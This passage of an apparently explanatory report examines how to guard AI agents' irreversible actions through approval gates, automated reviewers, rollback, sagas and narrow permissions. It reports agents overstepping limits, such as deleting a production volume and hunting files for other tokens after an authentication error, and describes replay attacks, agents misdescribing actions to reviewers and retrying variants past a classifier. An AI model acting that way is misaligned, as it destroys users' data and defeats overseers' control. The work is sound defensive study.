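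Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. A service that checks only the token's signature will accept it again. This worked in both of the researchers' trials, whereas a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

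ACRFence, their proposed defence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs each irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It is supposed to ignore details that naturally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and to focus on those that reflect the purpose of the call, such as the amount and the recipient. ACRFence then responds in one of three ways:

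- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the call again.
- If the purpose has changed, for instance because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the earlier record. The call can proceed only as part of an explicit new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the attempt.

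The new branch matters because people sometimes restore an agent so that it can try something different. A rule that blocked every changed request would make checkpoints much less useful.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not yet built ACRFence, so the accuracy of its comparisons is unknown. They acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a call or that an attacker could deceive it. If the model fails to recognise a retry, the supplier gets paid twice. The model could also mistake a genuine second payment of the same amount for a retry, in which case the supplier would not receive that payment but the agent would hold what looks like a valid receipt.

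*Resume Means Resume* (2026) proposes REMIT, a related defence that runs inside the software running the agent, so it has to measure how many calls it actually intercepts. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) credits ACRFence with demonstrating both attacks, but argues that neither ACRFence nor other earlier work comprehensively analyses the security of checkpoints and rollback.

ACRFence would not fully solve the problem with invoice 20 either. In the example with Bob, the bank's reply arrived before the crash, so ACRFence would have a reply to return. No reply arrived for invoice 20, so the log would show that the agent had sent the payment, but only the bank could confirm whether it had gone through.

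## The case for asking before an irreversible action

Supporters of confirmation gates point out that asking about a deletion takes perhaps a minute, while a mistaken deletion can permanently destroy months of work. The reviewer may also know something that the agent does not.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for asking because it increases the loss from a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is a mistake, *d* the probability that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss if the mistake goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the pause. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a pause costs $1 and the reviewer notices half of all mistakes. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000, asking is worthwhile when more than one deletion in 5,000 is a mistake. If a backup cuts the loss to $10, asking is worthwhile only when more than one deletion in five is a mistake.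 These figures are invented, and *c* can be much larger if an agent sits idle overnight. The benefit also depends on *d*, because asking prevents no losses if the reviewer never notices mistakes.

Anthropic writes in its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, that Claude often sees only part of a situation and cannot always verify a claim or consult a colleague before acting. Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise a concern or ask for clarification instead of taking drastic unilateral action. It wants Claude to do this early, like a surgeon who declines a doubtful operation instead of stopping partway through. At PocketOS, a prompt naming the volume would at least have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion.

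Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue for deciding how far to trust an agent at each tool call rather than once at the start. Someone who connects an agent to a mailbox in the morning cannot foresee every email it will try to send that afternoon. When the agent tries to send one, the user can check the recipient and the text.

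Several large developers build approval steps into their agents or recommend them. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies that build agents to require human approval for high-risk actions.

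### How a gate works

Suppose an agent is tidying a shared drive and wants to delete a folder of old drafts that holds 12 files. A well-designed gate handles the call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes for business software, the system saves the whole call, including the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to.
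2. It classifies the call. Under the baseline in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an agent can read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval.
3. It shows the reviewer the exact action and its consequences, for instance that the deletion will remove 12 files, that a colleague edited three of them this week and that no backup exists.
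4. It waits. If nobody answers in time, AWS advises passing the request to another reviewer or falling back on a safe outcome, which usually means blocking the action.
5. It executes or refuses. After an approval, it runs the saved call, so the agent has no opportunity to change the parameters. After a refusal, it gives the agent the reviewer's reason.

AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final risk rating of each call. If a language model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, a malicious document could cause the model to rate a dangerous call as low-risk.

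AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action, because the command alone gives them little to judge. But an agent can misdescribe its own action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose that trusted software write the description from the call itself and put any explanation by the agent in a box marked as untrusted. Reviewers can then read the agent's reasoning without having to rely on it.

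An agent can keep working while it waits for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent learns that its call is pending and can carry on with other tasks until the answer arrives. This saves time, but the agent could use that time to change the files or records that the reviewer is considering.

### What the person approves

In a task with 40 calls that change something, an agent might edit 38 files that have a version history, delete one folder that has no backup, and email a client. It would ask the user 40 times if it needed approval for every change, but only twice if it needed approval just for irreversible actions. A user who approved the whole plan would answer once.

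If an agent asks before every write, nobody has to decide in advance which writes are irreversible, but the user has to stay at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a developer cannot start a large task under such settings and walk away. Asking only before irreversible actions frees the user for most of the task, but the agent can then run an irreversible call without asking if the call is misclassified as reversible.

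Plan approval catches a different kind of error, a misunderstanding of the task, before there is anything to undo. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan before it edits anything. The user can rewrite the plan, approve it or send it back. However, approving a plan is a poor substitute for approving an irreversible call unless the plan specifies the exact target. A plan that includes "remove outdated drafts" doesn't identify the files, and the agent may choose them an hour later. Claude Code therefore lets a user approve the plan and still review each edit.

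A platform can also hand the call back to the application that uses the agent. Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, offers two versions of this. With user confirmation, the application shows the function's name and parameter values, and the user answers yes or no. With return of control, the application receives the call and can check, change or reject it, or show it to someone. For example, a shop's software could automatically reduce a refund that exceeds the original price. But the shop's developers have to build the safeguards themselves, including what happens when a customer never answers.

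### Tying an approval to one action

Suppose the reviewer approves deleting the drafts folder at 10:00, when it holds 12 files. The call joins a queue and runs at 11:30. By then, colleagues have moved another 28 files into the folder. The agent runs the command exactly as approved and deletes 40 files, 28 more than the reviewer agreed to.

European payment rules address part of this problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. Approval for $500 to one supplier therefore cannot authorize $5,000 or a payment to someone else. The researchers want approval given to an agent to be just as specific, to expire, and to work only once.

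Approving exact arguments would not save the 28 new files, because the folder's name hasn't changed. The approval must also depend on the current state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves payment of invoice 4711 shortly before the company blocks the vendor. The payment request is the same, but the approval no longer applies. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single execution.

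A gate could record the names and contents of the 12 files in the drafts folder at 10:00 and compare them with the folder at 11:30. It would find the extra files and request approval again. A colleague could still add a file between the comparison and the deletion, so it is safer for the approved call to name the 12 files instead of the folder.

EffectMatch also checks what an action does before making it permanent, where the database allows this. It makes the change provisionally, compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones, and cancels everything if they differ. This can reveal effects that don't appear in the call, such as a notification that a database rule creates whenever an invoice changes. In tests on 12 business tasks, with 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault, EffectMatch rejected every mismatch and allowed every clean run. The researchers chose the faults,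 however, and the method can't check actions such as a payment to an outside bank, because better engineering cannot make it possible to send one provisionally and inspect the result.

Expiry is still necessary because a gate compares only what it can measure. If a customer phones to withdraw a request, the database might stay the same. A short expiry limits how long an approval stays valid after the reasons for it are gone.

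In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a single-use approval for one exact call is spent even if the tool fails. This can be annoying when the failure was harmless, but it is sensible because a failed call may still have taken effect, as with invoice 20 in the payment example. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similarly narrow rule in Codex. When the automated reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions later.

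### When an approval outlasts the credential

An agent's credentials can also expire during a long wait for approval. Suppose an agent receives a one-hour access token at 17:30 and asks at 17:45 to delete a closed customer's records. Its manager has gone home and doesn't approve the request until 08:30 the next day. The token expired 14 hours earlier, so the service rejects the call. If the gate has already marked the approval as used, the manager must approve the deletion again.

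The order of the checks can prevent this. After the manager answers, the gate should obtain a fresh token, then confirm that the approval is still valid and the records have not changed, and only then mark the approval as used and run the call. If a fresh token requires someone to sign in, the gate can show the sign-in prompt on the same screen as the approval.

Fetching the credential after the approval is better than issuing a 24-hour token, which would also avoid the failure but would leave an idle agent with a usable credential all night. If the company revoked the agent's access overnight, the manager's approval of one deletion does not restore it, and the gate should stop and report the conflict.

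Waiting for approval can also end the agent's session. AWS's AgentCore Runtime, a service for running agents, supports approvals that take hours. But if the code that waits for a reviewer also blocks the service's health check, the runtime ends the session after 15 minutes without a response.

### The objection from frequent prompts

People may stop reading prompts if they see too many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of prompts, although most of those actions may well be harmless. AWS warns that people rubber-stamp approvals when every action is sent to them. In the earlier calculation, each additional prompt may lower *d* for all the others.

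Tired users also look for ways to avoid approval prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, this rule removes much of the protection. Others switch to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Asking for approval too often can therefore leave people less safe than asking occasionally.

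The usual advice is to require approval for only a few actions. AWS recommends pausing only where a person's judgment would change the outcome. It allows standing approvals for routine work, but each should cover a specific command, type of parameter or resource. The riskiest actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need regular reconfirmation. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox when harmless actions keep triggering reviews. For instance, users can permit the command that runs a project's tests without permitting every Python program.

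Asking for approval only before the few dangerous actions is a good way to reduce approval fatigue, but it makes each remaining decision more important. It also assumes that a developer can identify those actions in advance, which is difficult when reversibility depends on the setting.

### A model as the reviewer

Another way to spare people approval prompts is to let a model answer most of them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this model should be separate from the agent doing the task, which is under pressure to finish and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. Anthropic took this approach in Claude Code's auto mode, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic has since made it the default starting mode for most interactive sessions.

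Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews some of the agent's actions before they run. File reads and most edits inside the project need no review, partly because the user can inspect those edits through version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. When auto mode starts, it also suspends broad permissions, such as the one for all Python commands, which would otherwise let the riskiest calls skip review.

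The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same evidence again with step-by-step reasoning. This second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it directly. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also receives tool results and the agent's visible messages.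 Anthropic got worse results in its own tests when it included such material, but those tests don't show that OpenAI's reviewer would improve without it.

Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can then give the same command a different verdict in a clean project than in one with a day's uncommitted changes.

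The classifier applies more than 20 default rules against irreversible destruction, weakening security, accessing things the agent has no reason to trust, and trying to bypass review. It also checks whether the user authorized the specific action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The rules also block this kind of search.

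A user can lift some blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and this permission normally covers one action. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

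After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

When no person was present to ask, Anthropic's original design ended the process once blocks reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run in these cases, but Claude keeps working. False alarms therefore no longer end an overnight job, but an agent that keeps proposing variations gets more chances to find one that the classifier wrongly allows.

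Claude Code treats a few deletions more strictly, such as removing the user's whole home directory. In a terminal, auto mode shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is there can take as long as they need. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code treats the user as absent and immediately refuses further such deletions until the user sends a new message.

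## The case for making actions reversible

A confirmation gate prevents a loss only if somebody recognises the mistake before the action runs. Supporters of reversible design expect people and agents to miss some mistakes, so they want agents to work in environments where someone can undo the damage. Vanlightly argues that developers should plan for recovery as well as prevention. When building an agent, he would ask what damage its tools could do and whether anyone could undo it.

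*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts requests in ordinary English, explains why some mistakes are hard to foresee. In its example, a user asks the computer to delete all the log files in a folder. The request doesn't specify whether to include subfolders or hidden files, or what counts as a log file. Someone writing the command by hand would have to decide, but someone typing a sentence may not think of these questions until the wrong files are gone. Because that user didn't write the commands, they may also notice the damage much later.

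The owner of a missing file has better evidence of a mistake than a reviewer who sees only a proposed deletion. But undoing a mistake depends on somebody noticing it in time. Let *u* be the probability that someone does, *r* the cost of undoing the mistake, and *L* the loss if nobody notices in time. The average loss per mistake is then *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *L*. Suppose losing a folder costs $10,000, restoring it costs $10, and the chance of noticing in time is 90 percent. The average loss is then $1,009. Halving the cost of restoration saves only $4.50, while raising the chance of noticing to 95 percent saves about $500. Keeping old versions for longer is therefore more valuable than making restoration quicker.

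### Ways to keep an action reversible

A snapshot is a copy of a system's whole state at one moment, and a version history keeps earlier versions of each file or record. Gyawali and colleagues propose a form of version history called an inverse overlay. Each command changes the real files, but the system first saves the old versions in a layer that belongs to that command. The user can later restore some or all of these versions without undoing the commands that followed. Discarding the layer frees disk space and makes the change permanent.

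An agent can also work on a copy and leave the original alone until the user accepts the result. This suits tasks that should change nothing, such as a search, because the system can throw the copy away at the end. It is less convenient for long tasks, because other programs can't see the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and the user can no longer discard them after that. Gyawali and colleagues therefore prefer inverse overlays, which let people use the changed files for weeks and still undo the changes.

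Soft deletion hides an item but keeps its data for a set period, as Railway now does for 48 hours after an agent deletes a volume. Delayed execution holds an action so that the user can cancel it. For instance, an email program might wait 30 seconds before sending a message. Gyawali and colleagues suggest a more elaborate delay for scripts that call outside services. The system would postpone each call and any code that needs its result, and ask the user for approval only after running everything else it could. In one data-analysis script, this would replace four approval prompts with one. The delay doesn't make the calls reversible, but it leaves more time to find a mistake while the work is still local.

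A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the files a command would delete. Gyawali and colleagues credit GoEX, an earlier system for running agents' actions, with proposing dry runs for calls to outside services. The service has to support dry runs, and the report can go out of date before the real run, just as an approval can when coworkers add files to a folder.

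Undoing local changes can be fast. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, reports a median rollback time of about four milliseconds in 15 scripted trials. Purchases and bookings are harder to undo because a snapshot of the user's computer doesn't include a seller's or airline's records, so they need a compensating action, such as a cancellation.

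### The saga

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to organise compensation for databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. A long transaction holds resources and makes shorter ones wait, so *Sagas* proposes splitting it into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, called a saga. These take effect one at a time, and other users' transactions can run between them. Each transaction Ti has a compensating transaction Ci that makes up for it.

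The database guarantees that either every step finishes or the compensations run. If T1 to Tj have finished and the next step fails, the sequence is:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. The failed step needs no compensation, since a failed transaction changes nothing. But with an outside service, the system must first confirm that the step failed. If the connection dropped, as it did with invoice 20 in the payment example, the step may have succeeded.

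Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, give the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings. The prices and cancellation terms here are invented:

| Step | Booking | Price | Compensation | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel for a fee | $150 |
| T2 | Berlin hotel | $600 | Cancel free of charge | $0 |
| T3 | Train to Cologne | $80 | None, as the ticket is non-refundable | $80 |
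| T4 | Cologne hotel | $300 | Cancel for a fee | $50 |
| T5 | Flight home | $950 | Cancel for a fee | $150 |

Suppose the agent makes the first four bookings and then finds that the flight home has sold out. It cancels the Cologne hotel, cannot cancel the train, and cancels the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. The traveller loses $280. If the agent had left the train until last, the loss would have been $200, because it would not yet have bought the ticket. If it had also booked the flight home straight after the flight out, the loss would have been only the $150 fee. A step without compensation should therefore go last, and a step that is likely to fail should go early, though some orders are impossible because the hotel dates depend on the flights.

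In its guide to sagas, Microsoft calls the point of no return the pivot. In the improved order, the pivot is buying the train ticket. The agent can cancel everything before then, but afterwards it has to finish the remaining steps, so they should be safe to repeat until they succeed. For example, adding the trip to the traveller's calendar is safe to repeat if doing so doesn't create a second entry. In separate guidance on compensation, Microsoft advises developers to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks.

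Good ordering can't prevent every problem. If the hotels were non-refundable too, the agent might buy one and then find the other full. It could check both for vacancies first, but someone else might take the last room between the check and the booking. And if the train sold out at the end, cancelling everything would cost $350 in fees, so looking for another train would make more sense than running the compensations.

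### Sagas for agents

SagaLLM applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, the models suggest itineraries and the user picks one. The system turns that itinerary into a saga and defines a compensation for each booking before making any. If a booking fails, the system cancels earlier ones, replans the affected part of the trip, and asks the user to approve the new plan.

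Chang and Geng keep the information needed for cancellation outside the models' contexts, because models can lose track of earlier details in a long task. The record includes confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, the reasons for each choice, and a graph of which bookings depend on others. If the flight to Berlin falls through, the system can follow the graph to the Berlin hotel and then to the train.

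One of their experiments shows why an outside record of the constraints might help. They asked models to plan a Thanksgiving dinner in Boston, then told them that one guest's flight would land three hours late. Claude 3.7's new plan broke four rules that were still in its context. It left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for the one-hour drive from the airport, cut the time for side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes, and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30. OpenAI's o1 kept to the rules but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned. Because the experiment, from March 2025, involved planning a dinner rather than cancelling real bookings, it gives little evidence of how well the compensations would work.

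Chang and Geng say that a failure ends in a return to the original state, but in their own flight example the airline keeps a cancellation fee.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recovery to leave to a language model. *POLAR* criticizes SagaLLM for relying on compensations that a model generates. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps the model out of the recovery. It logs each action and, when the task can't continue, compensates for the logged actions in reverse order. Vanlightly also doubts that agents should repair their own mistakes, because the false belief behind a mistake can spoil the repair. The Gemini agent, for example, looked for the lost files in a folder that had never existed. A fixed program that works from a log isn't affected by the agent's false beliefs, although it still needs a correct compensation for each tool.

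### Rolling back the context and the world

A harness can always roll back an agent's context, but not always the world. *Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes by how far someone can undo their effects on the world:

- Idempotent actions, in the paper's use of the word, leave the world unchanged. Reading a file is one example.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file and then deleting it.
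- Compensable actions have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

The paper uses these classes to define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose an agent that plans events has eight tools. Three only read information, three make changes that the agent can exactly undo, one books a venue that charges for cancellation, and one pays a non-refundable deposit. The ratio of the first six tools to the total is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A developer can calculate this ratio before the task begins and raise it by changing the tools, such as by replacing the deposit with a free 24-hour hold.

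The paper also claims that in a run of *n* actions, on average at least (1 − ρ) × *n* will be costly or impossible to undo. For 100 actions by the event planner, that would be at least 25. The claim holds if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but agents rarely do. The event planner might read information 95 times, book four venues and pay one deposit, in which case only five actions would be costly or impossible to undo. The ratio also gives a $50 deposit the same weight as a $50,000 one. It is useful for comparing sets of tools, but it does not predict how much damage a run could do.

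The paper's central argument doesn't depend on that claim. If a user changes a request after the agent has paid a deposit, a better model cannot recover the money. Only better tools or a different order of steps can reduce such costs. A better model can still help by waiting to pay the deposit until the user has settled the date.

The researchers tested recovery from changed requests by running agents on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and changing the request partway through. Each change contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and continues from there. With DeepSeek-V3, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A language model rated the results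 of the two approaches 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Carrying on with the new request without undoing anything scored 2.78. Rollback's advantage over this simpler method was smaller with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.18 points) and GPT-4o-mini (0.03 points). The tools were simulated, so every compensating action was easier than a real one, such as persuading a venue to return a deposit.

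Few agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct an agent's stored facts, so even fewer can reverse an outside effect, such as a payment.

### Undo across several services

An agent can reverse a payment or a booking only if the service offers a way to do it. Gyawali and colleagues propose that services provide an undo stub for each action, a command that a program can call to reverse it. The service's developers would write the undo routine, because they know what reversing the action involves. A cloud company might shut down a server that an agent started by mistake but refuse to refund the charge, and some actions would have no undo.

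With each reply, the service would also return an undo context, which contains the conditions for undoing the action, such as a deadline, and the information needed to undo it. A service that calls others would combine their undo contexts with its own limits. Suppose an agent books a trip through a travel site at 10:00. The airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and the hotel for 30 minutes. The travel site would give the agent the earlier deadline, so the agent could undo the whole trip only until 10:30. After that, it could still cancel the flight but not the hotel.

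With these deadlines, a harness could ask the traveller to check the trip by 10:20, or it could choose a hotel with a longer deadline if the traveller is asleep. It would also have to keep the agent's credentials working, because cancelling a booking requires access just as making one does. If the agent's token expires at 10:15 and nobody is there to renew it, the agent can't use the last 15 minutes of the undo period.

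Undo stubs and undo contexts are still a proposal. They would require work from many companies, some of which profit from non-refundable sales. The travel site's answer would also be only as reliable as the information from the airline and the hotel.

### Rolling back without repeating the mistake

Restoring only an agent's context can make it repeat an action, as when the restored agent paid Bob twice. Restoring only the world leaves the agent believing that files or bookings still exist when they don't. Restoring both avoids these problems but erases what the agent learned from its mistake, so it may make the same mistake again.

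*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but separates lessons that remain true after a rollback from those that don't. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and then gets stuck. After a rollback to the start, it is still true that the drawer contains a key, but not that the agent is holding it.

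The Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR) system saves a checkpoint before each action. The agent can request a review when it is stuck, and the system also schedules reviews in case the agent misses a problem. By default, the next scheduled review comes after four to eight steps, and sooner if the last one found signs of trouble. At each review, a language model decides whether the agent should continue or roll back. For a rollback, the model first finds the stretch where the task probably went wrong. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch that would remove the problem, to save as much good work as possible.

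Before restoring that checkpoint, RIR updates a memory that the rollback will not erase. The memory contains the goal, facts about the environment, the progress of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current position and possessions, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. They used three models and compared RIR with five other methods, including a plain agent without any recovery system. The table gives average success rates across the three kinds of task:

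| Model | Plain agent | Best of the five other methods | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2 percent | 43.9 percent | 47.0 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 percent | 62.9 percent | 69.4 percent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 percent | 73.5 percent | 76.5 percent |

RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was general questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.6 percent and RIR scored 50.7. Reflexion keeps lessons but doesn't roll anything back. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

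They also tested RIR with parts removed. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full system succeeded 76.8 percent of the time. Keeping the lessons without rolling back gave 70.5 percent, and rolling back without the lessons gave 69.4 percent, barely above the plain agent's 67.9. GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method, reached only 53.5 percent on the same tasks. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with less than once for RIR. Rollback can therefore do more harm than good if an agent uses it too often or learns nothing from it.

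The experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they avoided lasting harm. A simulated house can be reset exactly to its earlier state, and for the general questions the researchers restored the files in the agent's workspace. The results support letting agents retry within such an environment, but they don't show that an agent could recover just as well after emailing a customer.

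### Disclosure, cost and deleted backups

Undo cannot retrieve leaked information, which is the clearest objection to relying on it. If an agent sends a private key to an outside service, restoring every file on the computer doesn't make the key secret again. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a unit of agent work. If the unit fails, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them until no invalid side effects remain. No system can guarantee that result once the wrong person has read a message. The classes in *Revisable by Design* also understate the risk of leaks. The paper counts fetching a web page as harmless, although the address itself can reveal a social security number. It counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, but a correction would do little about leaked salaries.

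Gyawali and colleagues accept that undo can't reverse the disclosure of information. Their design blocks network access unless the user allows it. They also suggest tracing the contents of outgoing requests back to local files, so that the system could warn the user before a private key, for example, left the computer. These measures are permissions and confirmation gates rather than forms of undo. Reversible design can still help by letting the agent do all its drafting and editing locally, so that only the final message needs approval.

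Compensation has other drawbacks besides cancellation fees. The compensating action can fail, for instance because the hotel's website is down. And because each step of a saga takes effect immediately, other people can act on it before the saga finishes. While an agent held the last seat on a flight, the airline may have turned away another traveller, and cancelling the booking doesn't help that person. Compensation is harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

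Even on one computer, undoing an early change can break later work. Gyawali and colleagues propose giving each file a version number, so that the system can warn the user if the file has changed since the action being undone. But if an agent installs one program and then a second that depends on it, undoing only the first installation breaks the second program, and comparing file versions might not reveal the problem.

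Supporters can reply that undoing a mistake usually does less harm than leaving it in place, and that developers can often estimate that harm in advance. The five-plane architecture, for example, classifies each action beforehand as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind. This reply is convincing for a $150 cancellation fee but less so when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to the risk.

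Backups don't protect against an agent that can delete them. At PocketOS, one token was enough to delete a volume and make its backups unavailable to the customer. Soft deletion has the same weakness if the agent can empty the recycle bin. Even an agent that cannot directly change or delete old versions may be able to cause their deletion. Gyawali and colleagues suggest automatically discarding the oldest versions when disk space runs low, so an agent that filled the disk with temporary files could erase the user's history by accident.

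Vanlightly recommends secure, read-only backups and a recovery process outside the agent. In practice, the program that makes the backups needs its own credential, which the agent must not be able to find or use. The backup system should also keep copies for a fixed period, whatever the agent does. Before relying on a backup to undo an agent's actions, a developer has to know exactly what the agent's credentials allow it to delete.

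## The case for narrow and short-lived permissions

An agent without permission to delete a backup cannot delete it, whatever it has concluded about the task or whatever instructions it has read on a web page. Confirmation gates and undo depend on somebody noticing a mistake, whereas with least privilege the service itself rejects the request.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system for limiting agents' access. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting. The agent might make room by deleting other events. If its credential can only read the calendar, the deletion fails, whether the agent misread the request or a hostile message manipulated it. If Crane's token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, as he believed it did, the agent's attempt to delete the volume would have produced only an error message.

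Restricting an agent's permissions can limit how bad its worst choice is, but it can't make the agent choose well among the actions it can still take.

### What a permission can limit

Permissions can limit an agent in several ways at once. The table shows five limits for the agent from the earlier payment example, which had to pay 40 supplier invoices of $500 each.

| Limit | Example | What it rules out |
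|---|---|---|
| Resource | The supplier account | Spending from the payroll account |
| Operation | Making payments | Adding a new payee |
| Amount | $500 per payment | A payment of $5,000 |
| Number of uses | 40 payments | A 41st payment |
| Time | Until 18:00 today | A payment tomorrow |

Together, these limits cap the loss at $20,000, even if every payment is wrong. Without the limits on time and number of uses, an agent stuck in a loop and paying once a minute could spend $30,000 an hour. None of the five limits would stop the agent from paying invoice 20 twice and leaving invoice 40 unpaid.

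AC4A mainly limits resources and operations. Each application describes its data as a tree, so that a calendar divides into years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an operation, such as read, write or create. When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the ones the user has granted:

needed − granted = remaining

The call goes ahead only if nothing remains.

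In a demonstration, the user granted permission to read their calendar for June 2026, so the agent could look for free days that month. AC4A blocked requests to read July and to add an event on 29 June, because permission to read doesn't include permission to create. To book a flight, the agent needed further permissions for that particular flight and for the user's credit card details. The same permissions worked for an agent that used the calendar's web page, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent saw them.

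Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often AC4A would prevent a real mistake. AC4A relies on each application to report correctly what a call does. If a calendar reports that a call reads January when it also reads half of February, the agent sees both. Limits on amounts are awkward because a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. AC4A has no single-use permissions, and every permission lasts until the user removes it.

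A user's limit can also fail to reach the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the agent's credential grants a general right to send mail, the mail service will also accept a message to Bob. The credential is genuine and the service checks it correctly, but the credential doesn't include the user's limit.

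Zhou and Zhang also argue that least privilege should influence which plan an agent chooses. Suppose an agent could write a report from a few approved records on the user's computer, or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Once it chooses the outside service, it needs every permission that plan requires, so there are no unnecessary permissions to remove. The agent should first look for an adequate plan that fits the permissions it already has, and request more only if it can't find one.

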